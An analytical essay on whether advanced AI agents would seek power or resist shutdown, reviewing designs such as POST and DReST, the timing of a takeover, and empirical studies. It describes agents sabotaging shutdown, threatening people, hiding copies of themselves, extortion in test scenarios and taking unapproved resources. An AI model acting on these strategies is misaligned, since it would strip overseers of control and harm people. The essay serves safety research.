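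Both points depend on what the agent wants. A warning that people will die wouldn't alarm an agent that only wants paperclips. Even an agent that wants what its overseer wants may not be safe. Byrnes describes one that resists shutdown, takes the overseer's brain apart to find out exactly which future the overseer prefers, and then brings that future about. Thorstad replies that defenders of the theorem have to argue for such extreme indifference to people's stated wishes, since an agent can be far from perfectly aligned and still heed an emphatic warning. He is right that this premise doesn't follow from the theorem, but designers who are unsure of an agent's goals can't assume that it cares about people's wishes either.

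### Rules against certain acts

One design gives the agent a strong preference against ever disabling its off switch, whatever the result, instead of assuming that the agent doesn't care about interference. Unlike an impact penalty, this preference doesn't require the agent to compare the whole world with a baseline.

However, a rule about the agent's own acts may not cover what its successors or tools do. The agent could build a second machine without the rule, which could then disable the off switch, or it could pay a person to disable it. If the agent's outcome preferences favour staying on, it has a reason to look for such gaps, and a more capable agent is better at finding them.

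Designers could widen the rule to require the agent to make sure nobody disables the switch. But the wider rule is an outcome preference, and it gives the agent a reason to guard the switch against everyone, perhaps by controlling anyone who might damage it. If there were several switches, the agent might disable one to save five others, which a conduct preference wouldn't allow.

A narrower alternative is to forbid any action that the agent expects to lead to the switch being disabled. Almost every action has some tiny chance of doing so, so the rule needs a threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the agent can take ten separate actions that each have a 0.9% risk, for a total risk of about 8.6%. The rule therefore has to apply to whole plans, including the expected behaviour of whatever the agent builds.

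According to Thorstad, Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent by hand to be averse to manipulating its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that designers need this training only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

### Agents that want to be shut down

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson take the opposite approach and propose giving an AI the final goal of being shut down. If such an agent became powerful enough to overcome every obstacle, it would presumably switch itself off, and few people would be hurt.

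*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a simple agent of this kind, from earlier work by Martin and colleagues. The agent receives a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where the reward is zero. It therefore shuts itself down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

People could get work out of an agent that wants to be shut down by keeping the switch out of its reach and promising to press it once the job is done. The agent then has a reason to get the switch pressed sooner. Suppose it loses one unit of utility for each step before shutdown, the job takes 100 steps, and frightening people into pressing the switch takes five. Doing the job yields −100, while a successful threat yields −5. Even if the threat works only half the time and the agent otherwise has to do the job, its expected utility is −5 − 0.5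 × 100 = −55. That is better than −100, so it makes the threat.

Thornley's version of the shutdown problem therefore requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad drops the ban on causing it, because we might want an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. That makes sense for an agent that warns people about a real danger, but an agent that wants shutdown for its own sake has a reason to create a danger so that people will shut it down.

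Wanting to be shut down protects the world only if the agent doesn't mind what happens afterwards. An agent that wants to shut down once has achieved its goal when it does, but one that wants to stay off forever has a reason to prevent people from restarting it. The surest way to do that might be to destroy every copy of its software and every laboratory that could rebuild it.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

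Thornley (2025) proposes that the agent should prefer one complete course of events to another only if it shuts down after the same amount of time in both. He calls each course of events a trajectory and defines its length as the time until shutdown, so the condition is named Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

For example, the agent prefers collecting six coins in one day to five in one day. It has no preference between five coins in one day and 50 in ten days, and it still has none if a coin is added to either option. The exploitation argument was supposed to rule out this kind of gap.

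Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies what he calls Neutrality+: the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability of each trajectory length. Suppose an agent with this property can either leave its off switch alone or give up one coin to make early shutdown less likely.

| Choice | Coins if it shuts down on day 1 | Coins if it runs until day 10 | Chance of shutdown on day 1 | Expected coins |
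|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 50 | 0.5 | 27.5 |
| Pay to resist shutdown | 4 | 49 | 0.1 | 44.5 |

An agent that maximises expected coins pays, because paying raises its average by 17. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each length is and compares the choices within each column. Paying leaves it with fewer coins whether it shuts down on day 1 or runs until day 10, so it doesn't pay. It wouldn't pay even if one coin could prevent early shutdown entirely. For the same reason, it wouldn't pay to shut down sooner.

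The argument doesn't cover resistance to shutdown that has other benefits for the agent. If a better battery helps the agent collect more coins in a single day, it will install the battery, even if this also makes it harder to switch off.

The agent still wants as many coins as possible for each trajectory length. If seizing a factory would bring in 500 coins by day 10 instead of 50, and wouldn't reduce what it collects by day 1, the agent seizes the factory. POST is meant to keep the switch working, but people still have to notice what the agent is doing and press the switch in time. If the agent also values coins that its machines collect after it shuts down, pressing the switch might not stop the machines.

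Thorstad argues that this safety has a drawback. He compares the agent to a taxpayer who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he is better off keeping the tax money. The taxpayer ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, Thornley's agent ignores the fact that some actions would give it more time to do useful work.

Suppose an agent can choose between a short run, where it collects one coin, and a long run, where it collects 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and gets 100. An agent that picks each length half the time gets 50.5 on average. Thorstad points out that this loss can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Designers could avoid some of it by setting the length themselves. But if a job requires the agent to keep itself running, the behaviour the designers want is hard to separate from resisting shutdown.

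### Training agents to be neutral about length

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward function for training such agents, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent faces the same kind of choice repeatedly, and its reward for coins shrinks each time it repeats a trajectory length. It therefore does best by choosing the length at random and collecting as many coins as it can within each run.

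The researchers score agents on two measures. Neutrality is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability that the agent chooses a particular length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of the run. An agent can therefore get a perfect score for usefulness while missing every coin it could have collected by running for longer.

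*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on language models and on agents in gridworlds, where an agent moves around a board collecting coins. The researchers trained the gridworld agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on boards they hadn't seen. The first version of the paper reports usefulness of 0.74 for both algorithms, and neutrality of 0.75 for PPO and 0.77 for A2C. The agents were more useful than ones trained with a conventional reward, by 11% for PPO and, in the latest figures, 17% for A2C. So neutrality didn't make them less efficient within a run, but the usefulness score doesn't include the loss that Thorstad describes.

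The same version also tested whether two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would pay to influence when they shut down. Their training hadn't included this kind of choice, but it cut the average probability of paying roughly in half. Qwen's probability fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's fell from 42% to 23%. For each model, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on at most 1% afterwards.

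These language-model figures call for caution because the researchers reported, in an update on 7 October 2026, that some of their earlier results were partly due to the order in which they listed the options. They repeated the experiments with four other models, three of them larger than the originals, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering. They report that the models still learned to be neutral and useful in unfamiliar contexts.

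Even taken at face value, a 30% chance that a dangerous system would give something up to influence its shutdown is far too high. The experiments show that developers can train roughly the intended preference gap and that it carries over to some new situations. But they used simple boards and written choices, so they can't establish that the gap would persist in an agent with long-term plans and a real opportunity to stop people from switching it off.

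### Is aversion to power as likely as attraction?

Tarsney accepts that conduct preferences would weaken his results. If an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, there is no situation in which we can be certain that it would seek power. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. The two would then cancel out on average, and the usefulness of power would still favor seeking it.

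A simple model supports this up to a point. Suppose taking power would improve the results by 0.5 from the agent's point of view. The agent also assigns a conduct value to the act itself, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s and s. It takes power if the sum of the two values is above zero.

| Strength of conduct preferences (s) | Chance that the agent takes power |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
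| 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 52.5% |

The chance is always above half, as Tarsney suggests. But as conduct preferences become stronger, knowing that power is useful tells us less about what the agent will do. If failure is likely enough that an attempt would worsen the expected results by 0.5, the chance in the middle row drops to 25%. Tarsney's point that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be alarming still applies to the last row.

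The model assigns a single conduct value to taking power. An agent that judged each method separately might reject force but accept persuasion, and the more methods it had, the more likely it would be to find an acceptable one. There may also be many ways of not taking power, each with its own conduct value. As with Dreamland, the result then depends on which differences the agent cares about.

The assumption of ignorance is harder to defend for real systems. Writers praise honesty and restraint far more often than seizing the world, and developers try to train AI systems to accept correction. But training that rewards success can also reward whatever helped achieve it, including getting around a person's objections. Either influence would break the symmetry between aversion and attraction, so Tarsney's suggestion is only a starting point until we have evidence about what training does.

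## Whether the agent would hurry

The first claim covers speed as well as scale, partly because, as MIRI argues, less can go wrong in a week than in a century. This gives the agent a reason to finish its plan quickly once it starts, but not a reason to start early. A burglar who wants to be in and out of a house in ten minutes may still watch it for a month first. To predict whether the agent would start early, we need to know what it would gain and lose by waiting.

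### When to stop preparing

Let p(t) be the agent's chance of success if it acts after t years of preparation. Waiting can also reduce what the agent expects to get from success, at three yearly rates:

- δ is impatience, or how much less the agent values the same result if it comes a year later.
- h is the risk that someone stops the agent or a rival overtakes it before it acts.
- e is physical loss, the share of useful resources that moves out of reach or goes to waste.

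If certain success today would be worth V, acting after t years is worth

V × p(t) × exp(−(δ + h + e)t)

where exp is the exponential function. The agent should keep preparing while this raises its chance of success by a larger percentage than the three losses take away. It should therefore act when

p′/p = δ + h + e

where p′ is the yearly increase in p. For example, if the agent has a 50% chance of success and the losses add up to 10% a year, another year of preparation is worthwhile only if it raises that chance to more than about 55%.

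Suppose an agent starts with a 10% chance of success, and each year of preparation removes about a tenth of its remaining chance of failure. Its chance of success after t years is then p(t) = 1 − 0.9 × exp(−0.1t). If r is the sum of the three losses, the agent acts when its chance of failure has fallen to r/(0.1 + r).

| What the agent loses by waiting | Yearly rate (r) | Time spent preparing | Chance of success when it acts |
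|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxies only | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 199 years | 99.9999998% |
| A small risk of being stopped | 0.01 | 23 years | 91% |
| A larger risk of being stopped | 0.1 | 6 years | 50% |
| Half of all value each year | 0.69 | 3.5 months | 13% |

All four agents could have the same abilities and the same final goal apart from its timing. The model assumes that the agent gets only one attempt. If it could try again after a failure, it would have less reason to prepare. If waiting didn't improve its chances, even the smallest loss from delay would be a reason to act at once.

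### What delay costs in an expanding universe

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year, even for something travelling at the speed of light. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that the region we can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Measured on a scale that factors out the expansion of space, its radius shrinks by about one light year a year. Since volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the yearly loss is

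e ≈ 3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

which agrees with Ord's figure of about one part in 5 billion. Waiting 1,000 years would therefore cost about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the total. An agent with no other reason to hurry would wait that long to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.0001%.

Longer delays would put more galaxies out of reach. Ord estimated that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, and a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would still be reachable. Three galaxies already move out of reach each year, but Ord argued in *The precipice* (2020) against a "grand strategy of haste", because the share of the total is what matters. These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, and the limits might not apply if the universe's expansion turned out not to accelerate.

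Stars also burn fuel while the agent waits. A star like the Sun shines for around ten billion years, so it uses about 10⁻¹⁰ of its lifetime's fuel each year. Including this loss would raise e by only about half. The loss is smaller still for an agent that can extract energy from matter more efficiently than stars do, since stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. An agent with satiable goals may not need any of the lost fuel.

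Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had already weighed delay against risk for human colonisation of space. He estimated that each second of delay in colonising the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, loses humanity the potential for about 10²⁹ human lives simulated on computers. He still concluded that reducing risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the date of colonisation only by years or decades. He judged that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. With Ord's rate of loss, it would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

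Bostrom was writing about what utilitarians should do, but the calculation applies to any agent whose utility adds up over a large region and doesn't depend much on when things happen. He reached a different conclusion for people who care only about those who are already alive or will exist anyway. They have to balance safety against speed, because people who die of old age in the meantime will never benefit. Around 0.75% of the people alive today die each year. For each year of delay, an agent that wanted as many of them as possible to benefit would lose nearly 40 million times as large a share of what it values as an agent that only wanted galaxies, so an agent may hurry because it cares about people.

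### How soon expansion could begin

An agent that did want to start early might not need much time. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. In their plan, machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the energy to mine the planet and launch more solar collectors into orbit around the Sun. Each batch of material takes five years to turn into working collectors, but the process grows exponentially because the new collectors power further mining. The machines finish dismantling Mercury after about 31 years, removing most of the planet in the last four.

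The collectors could then power the launches. If each probe carried a 30-gram replicator and used a fusion rocket to slow down on arrival, the collectors would capture enough energy in six hours to send two probes at 80% of the speed of light to each of about 760 million galaxies. If each replicator weighed 500 tons, a much more conservative assumption, the launches would take 11,400 years. Even with that delay, the agent would lose only about two millionths of the reachable universe.

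Armstrong and Sandberg describe technology that doesn't exist, and they acknowledge that small changes to their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust would greatly increase the energy required. Ten times as much large-particle dust would make it difficult to get beyond the Local Group. Their estimates still make it plausible that a superintelligent agent could dismantle a planet within decades.

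An agent without rivals might start launching probes early just because they take so little of its energy. It could replace any that failed, and waiting would lose it a few galaxies a year. But an agent can't easily recall probes that travel at nearly the speed of light. Ord points out that the values of a civilisation spread over many galaxies might drift until it no longer pursued its original aims. An agent that cared about its original aims would want to be sure its probes would keep them, and it could spend a thousand years on this with almost no loss.

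### Impatient agents have less use for the stars

Strong impatience gives an agent a reason to hurry, but it also makes slow projects nearly worthless to it. Suppose an agent discounts the future by 1% a year. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so anything the agent launched would take at least 2.5 million years to get there. By then, the discount would have multiplied the value of anything it did there by exp(−25,000), which has more than 10,000 zeros after the decimal point. Most reachable galaxies are much further away. Ord calculates that reaching half of the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years, even at the speed of light.

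For an agent that loses half of all value each year, even building solar collectors from Mercury may not be worthwhile. Energy available in 31 years is worth about one two-billionth as much to it as energy available today, and Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output. If the agent's utility is proportional to the energy it uses, it would be roughly indifferent between having Earth's sunlight from today and having the Sun's entire output from the day the collectors were finished. It would act within months, but mostly with resources already nearby.

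An impatient agent could pursue distant projects by pausing itself until the results arrived. This would work if it discounted the time it experiences rather than calendar time, as Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest an advanced civilisation might in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. Such an agent would be impatient only while it was running, so it would also have less reason to start early.

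Impatience therefore can't easily support all of the first claim. An agent that discounts calendar time steeply enough to act this year for that reason alone places almost no value on reaching other galaxies. If it is patient enough to want them, it has no reason to hurry unless something threatens its chances of reaching them.

### Rivals and the risk of being stopped

The risk h can be large even for a perfectly patient agent, because AI developers regularly replace their systems and the replacement may have different goals. If an agent with the success curve in the table expects to last only a year on average, h is about 1, and it should act immediately despite having only a 10% chance of success. This assumes that it would lose everything if replaced. If its successor would share most of its goals, or its developers had credibly promised it something for cooperating, it would have less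 to lose by waiting.

Rivals can make an agent hurry even if nobody plans to switch it off. Suppose two equally capable agents are preparing to take control and can see each other's progress. Each can try once, and if one tries and fails, the other wins. The agent that moves first therefore wins with probability p, and the other wins with probability 1 − p, so moving first is better once p exceeds one half. With the same success curve, each agent would want to move first after about six years, although either would prepare for 199 years if it were alone. Both might prefer to divide the resources and avoid this risk, but only if each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

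MIRI thinks a possible rival could force the agent to act before it is ready, but MIRI's supplement also gives a reason for the agent to wait. MIRI expects the agent to avoid suspicion until people can no longer stop it. For example, the agent might put a copy of itself in a solar-powered trailer in the desert. It might also hire people for small, separate tasks, without any of them knowing about the others, until it had factories of its own.

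In the model, a hidden copy lowers h, which makes it worthwhile for the agent to prepare for longer. Humans might then see no change for years, followed by a very rapid one. The delay could also help the agent if people kept giving it more control over factories, laboratories and computer networks, because its chance of success would rise without it doing anything. However, hiding doesn't stop someone else from building a rival. MIRI doesn't estimate how fast the agent's chances would improve or how soon a rival would appear, so we can't infer from its argument whether the agent would move after a week or after 20 years.

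Armstrong and Sandberg extend the argument about rivals to aliens. They point out that a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might still fear that others would take them and use them against it. It might therefore send out "police probes" that only stop others from expanding. On a human timescale, though, this isn't a strong reason to hurry. If an agent expected to meet aliens in about a billion years, h would be around 10⁻⁹ a year. That is five times the physical loss, but still far too small to make the agent skip a century of useful preparation.

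### Waiting for a colder universe

Some goals might even reward an agent for leaving its resources unused. Sandberg and colleagues propose this as an explanation for why we see no aliens. In their "aestivation hypothesis", advanced civilisations expand early and then lie dormant until the universe is much colder. (Aestivation is the summer equivalent of hibernation.)

The hypothesis is based on Landauer's principle, according to which erasing one bit of information releases at least

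kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, it will cool until it reaches a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in 1.4 trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation could then do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy. They chose computing because they expect nearly all goals to benefit from it.

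That is an enormous reward, but it accumulates very slowly. Spread over 1.4 trillion years, a factor of 10³⁰ works out at

ln(10³⁰) / (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹

a year, or one part in 20 billion. An agent with a higher combined rate of impatience and risk would do better not to wait for the end of the cooling. If it had a one in ten billion chance each year of losing its store of energy, for instance, it would almost certainly lose everything before the wait was over, and even a reward of 10³⁰ wouldn't make up for that. The yearly gain from cooling is also smaller than the yearly loss of reachable galaxies, so it gives the agent no reason to put off expanding.

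Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the reward for waiting doesn't exist under present conditions. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer must get rid of its disorder by heating the background radiation, but the universe is full of other things that can absorb it. An agent with a hot object and a cold one can use the temperature difference to run an engine that erases bits, putting the disorder into the cold object, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium with each other, not on the temperature of space.

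By this argument, a civilisation gains nothing by waiting before it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling of the universe gives it an extra reason to control as much matter as possible, even matter that is already in equilibrium. Their reply is persuasive because the original paper never explains why a civilisation couldn't use these other stores. They caution that both arguments rely on a simplified model of the background radiation, which may fail in the very distant future.

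Ord describes another reason to delay, which doesn't depend on temperature. A civilisation that wanted to avoid attention could spread quietly and put off visible activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer reach anyone outside the region the civilisation would eventually settle. If it was patient and had little need for the starlight wasted in the meantime, it would lose very little by hiding.

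In both scenarios, the agent secures resources early but waits to use them. Most of its reasons to hurry apply only until it has secured them, because a rival can take unguarded resources and distant galaxies move out of reach. While it waits, it might still restrict anyone living among those resources. Sandberg and colleagues expect a dormant civilisation to leave machines on guard, and these might prevent younger civilisations from launching self-copying probes. A patient agent could similarly leave Earth's oceans and mountains untouched for millions of years while controlling what people are allowed to build.

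## Which preferences AI training produces

Real AI systems get their preferences, if they have any, from training. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. According to the orthogonality thesis, the trained system could have almost any final goal, so we need other arguments and tests to judge which goals are likely.

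### From long tasks to wants

Nate Soares, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), argued that an AI system can hardly become good at long, difficult tasks without coming to want things. He defined wanting only by behavior. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

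Long tasks call for this kind of persistence because no plan made in advance can cover every surprise. Suppose each step of a task has a 10% chance of an unexpected problem. One system gives up at the first problem, while another gets past 95% of them.

| Steps in the task | Success rate if it gives up | Success rate if it gets past 95% of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 98% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 78% |
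| 200 | Less than one in a billion | 37% |

Training that rewards success on long tasks therefore strongly favours systems that get past obstacles. Training on short tasks favours them much less.

Soares was answering people who pointed out that language models hadn't turned out to want much. He regarded this as nearly the same fact as the models' poor performance on long tasks in 2023. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so by his argument they should now behave more as if they wanted things.

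He also claimed, while acknowledging that he argued for it even less, that a system need not want what its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected humans for having many descendants, but people want things like good food, warmth and admiration, and they invented birth control. Similarly, an AI might end up with a messy set of wants that happened to accompany success in training. If people then tried to shut it down, it would treat them as another obstacle.

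Ngo and colleagues argue that training with human feedback rewards a model for getting useful results and for appearing harmless, since people can reward only the appearance of harmlessness. In one experiment, people trained a simulated claw to grab a ball, but it learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it were holding the ball. Ngo and colleagues expect such mistakes to become harder to notice as models learn more about the people who judge them.

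### Wants that a new prompt can change

Christiano objected in a comment on Soares's essay that Soares uses "want" in two ways. If a system pursues X whenever someone prompts it to get X, it wants X by Soares's definition, but people can make it want something else by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous are about wants that people can't control or test for. Another commenter described this as the difference between being able to pursue goals and having a goal.

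Chess programs show how narrow a want can be. Soares counts them as wanting something to a limited degree, because they steer the board towards checkmate whatever their opponent does. But a commenter pointed out that if you turn the board over or refuse to move the program's pieces, it does nothing to stop you. Similarly, an AI could be relentless about fixing a piece of software without caring whether anyone lets it run tomorrow. To predict whether it will resist people, we need to know what it treats as an obstacle, which we can't infer from its success rate.

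Soares's defenders replied to Christiano that a simple program can repeatedly ask a language model for the next step towards a goal and then carry it out. Even if the model has no preferences of its own, the two together keep steering towards the goal. Christiano is right that people choose the goal in this case, but they may choose badly. Someone who tells such a system to make as much money as possible has given it an open-ended preference for as long as it runs.

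Wants may also come and go. One commenter compared many human desires to an apple pie business, which opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without anyone fighting to keep it open. Another replied that the business is only a means to things like money and status, and that people keep wanting those. If AI systems mostly had wants that come and go, we would have less reason to expect them to protect their goals from change.

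Reviewing the essay later, Byrnes wrote that it does not prove that humanity is doomed. An AI's wish to act with integrity could outweigh its wish to complete a task, as in his proposal for keeping humans in control. The AI's wants might not extend to situations where it could take control, or people might choose not to build systems that pursue long tasks without supervision. He voted against including the essay in a collection of the year's best posts, partly because it discusses none of these possibilities.

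The dispute is hard to settle partly because people haven't agreed on how to measure whether an AI is a mere tool. One commenter offered to bet that AI would be able to write good novels while remaining about as much of a mere tool as GPT-4. Others replied that nobody knew how to measure that, and that this was nearly the whole disagreement.

### Would learning from human text be enough?

Thorstad criticises a related argument, which he calls the argument from misalignment. The argument is that people will soon deploy many misaligned AI agents, meaning agents with goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, and that such agents would probably pursue things such as power until humanity permanently lost control.

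The two premises require different kinds of misalignment. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to disempower anyone. The second premise is plausible only if the misalignment is much worse, as in an agent that considers human disempowerment far less bad than it is. Thorstad accepts that training produces errors, but he doubts that they are this large.

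Thorstad argues that the known errors that can look alarming came from very simple systems. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys in places where keys were scarce, and when researchers moved it to a place full of keys, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. A model that has learned from text on nearly every subject can explain why collecting useless keys is a mistake, and Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems encounter more situations.

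Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), make a more specific argument about language agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading the other residents to vote for him.

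Developers can give a language agent a goal by writing it down. When researchers tried to teach an older kind of agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over instead. A language agent would get the instruction in English and know that flipping the brick isn't stacking. If its goal were to open chests, it would collect only the keys it needed. It would still have instrumental goals, but it would drop them once they stopped being useful.

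Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much this reduces the risk. They start from figures by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the chance that safe AI is much harder to build than dangerous AI (0.4), that some systems then seek power (0.65), that this disempowers humanity (0.4), and that the result is an existential catastrophe (0.95):

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

If language agents reduce the first and third numbers tenfold and the second by half, the risk falls to 0.05%. If they reduce the first and third by only half and the second by a quarter, the risk is 1.9%. Both sets of reductions are illustrative and unsupported by measurements, so the calculation mainly shows how much the risk depends on the size of the reductions.

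They also consider whether the language model inside the agent might have goals of its own. They think this is less worrying than it sounds, because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and running the agent doesn't retrain the model. These points fit the agents of 2023 better than those of today. Developers now tell models that they are acting as agents, and train the models themselves with reinforcement learning. The agent may therefore pursue other goals besides the one written in its goal file.

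The argument also doesn't show that the agent's goal would be modest. A language agent told to make as many paperclips as possible would understand the instruction, but whether it stopped at running an ordinary factory would depend on what else it cared about.

### Does training make a system want reward?

If reinforcement learning made systems want reward for its own sake, a capable system might seize control of whatever produces the reward and guard it. Turner's 2022 argument against treating reward as an agent's goal implies that many common training methods are unlikely to produce such systems. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may come to want rubbish in bins without wanting the button pressed. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it could change what the robot wants.

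*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, cites the writer Gwern's objection that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. PlaNet, the planning system that Ngo and colleagues describe, seems to be an example, because it chooses the actions that its reward model scores highest. Whether a system aims at reward therefore depends on how it makes its choices. Turner has since accepted that reward-seeking is more likely than he first thought, partly because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins.

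Even if Turner is right about the robot, its training doesn't determine how broad its preference is. It might want this room to be tidy, or it might want all the rubbish in the world put away. Both preferences would have earned the same reward in a single room, but only the second would give a superintelligent robot a reason to act on a large scale.

The four arguments lead to different predictions:

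| Argument | Prediction about trained systems |
|---|---|
| Soares | Those that succeed at longer tasks also push past more obstacles, including people |
| Thorstad | More capable ones recognise more reasons against a plan and drop it |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Language agents take what their written goal requires and no more |
| Turner | They pursue things that went along with reward in training, not mainly the reward |

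### Telling tasks, imitation and lasting preferences apart

Suppose an agent is writing a report and delays a planned shutdown of its computer. It may be pursuing its given task and want time to finish the report. It may be imitating AI characters in stories. Or it may have a lasting preference for staying on, which it would act on whatever its task was. The first claim about superintelligent agents is most worrying if they have lasting preferences about the world, although an open-ended task could have similar effects while it lasted.

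One observation can't separate these explanations, but changing the situation can help:

| Explanation | If staying on no longer helps with the task | If the prompt reads less like a story |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the task | The agent stops delaying shutdown | Little changes |
| Imitation | It may go on | The behaviour becomes rarer |
| Lasting preference | It goes on | Little changes |

These are tendencies, and a system could show a mixture of all three. A lasting preference should also appear across unrelated tasks, and the agent should be willing to give something up for it.

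The three are hard to distinguish in some of the best-known tests. In Palisade Research's shutdown tests, models working on simple maths problems often sabotaged a mechanism that would have switched them off. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that, according to a later analysis by researchers at Google DeepMind, unclear instructions and the wording of the prompt could explain much of this. A model told to finish a set of problems may see shutdown as an obstacle that its user would want it to avoid, in which case the tests detected pursuit of the task.

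In Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment, some models placed in fictional companies resorted to extortion or leaked information. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that manipulating the models' awareness of being tested changed their behavior. Anthropic's study shows that models can choose harmful actions without being told to. But a scenario with high stakes and a threat of replacement resembles a story about a dangerous AI, so it is hard to rule out that the models were imitating such stories.

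### Tests with ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* tested ten models as agents on seven office-style tasks rather than in dramatic scenarios. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to run short of money, and the agent could either scale the service down and ask for an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. Software checked the state of the computer afterwards to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the main results don't depend on the agent's account of its reasoning.

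Each task came in eight versions, including a baseline and versions in which the agent knew someone was watching, the rules were vague, the stakes were higher, or the official route was blocked. In two versions the agent had permission to use the shortcut, and in one of those the shortcut was useless. The researchers ran each model three times on every version of each task, for 168 runs per model and 1,680 in total.

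Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. About 57 of these came from two Gemini models, which took it in 17% of their runs. The other eight models together took it in about 2% of theirs. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of the cases.

Blocking the official route made the biggest difference, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 extra cases with 210 runs per version. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

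We would expect this pattern from agents trying to complete the task. They mostly followed the rules when they could finish that way, and some broke the rules when that was the only way to finish. An agent with a strong preference for resources for their own sake would have had a reason to take them in the baseline version too. The result gives some support to Soares, since some agents treated a rule as an obstacle to get past. But others did not, and most of the increase appeared only when the official route was closed.

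Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that their label describes what an agent did, not why. The total includes the versions that allowed the shortcut, so it isn't simply a rate of disobedience. Because a few models and tasks produced most of the cases, a different selection of either could have given a very different average.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested more directly whether agents take more than they need. They had seven frontier models administer a simulated Linux computer. For each task, they defined the minimum access and resources required and counted anything beyond that as possible power-seeking. A typical task was to create an account that could only read certain files. An agent that also gave itself extra permissions would have exceeded the minimum.

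Each model worked through ten jobs in one long conversation, so it could learn from earlier failures. In some conditions, the researchers warned the model in its instructions that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In others, they told it that reviewers would look for shortcuts. They did not tell it to seek power in any condition.

Other language models judged the records of all 2,800 jobs. They tended to be too strict, so Azarm and colleagues corrected the results using a sample judged by humans. The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. As a check, the researchers told models explicitly to seek power, and the judges caught every case.

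Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing for open-ended preferences. An agent that always had a use for more access would keep acquiring it after it had enough for the job. The models usually stopped once they had enough, as an agent that fit Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's description would.

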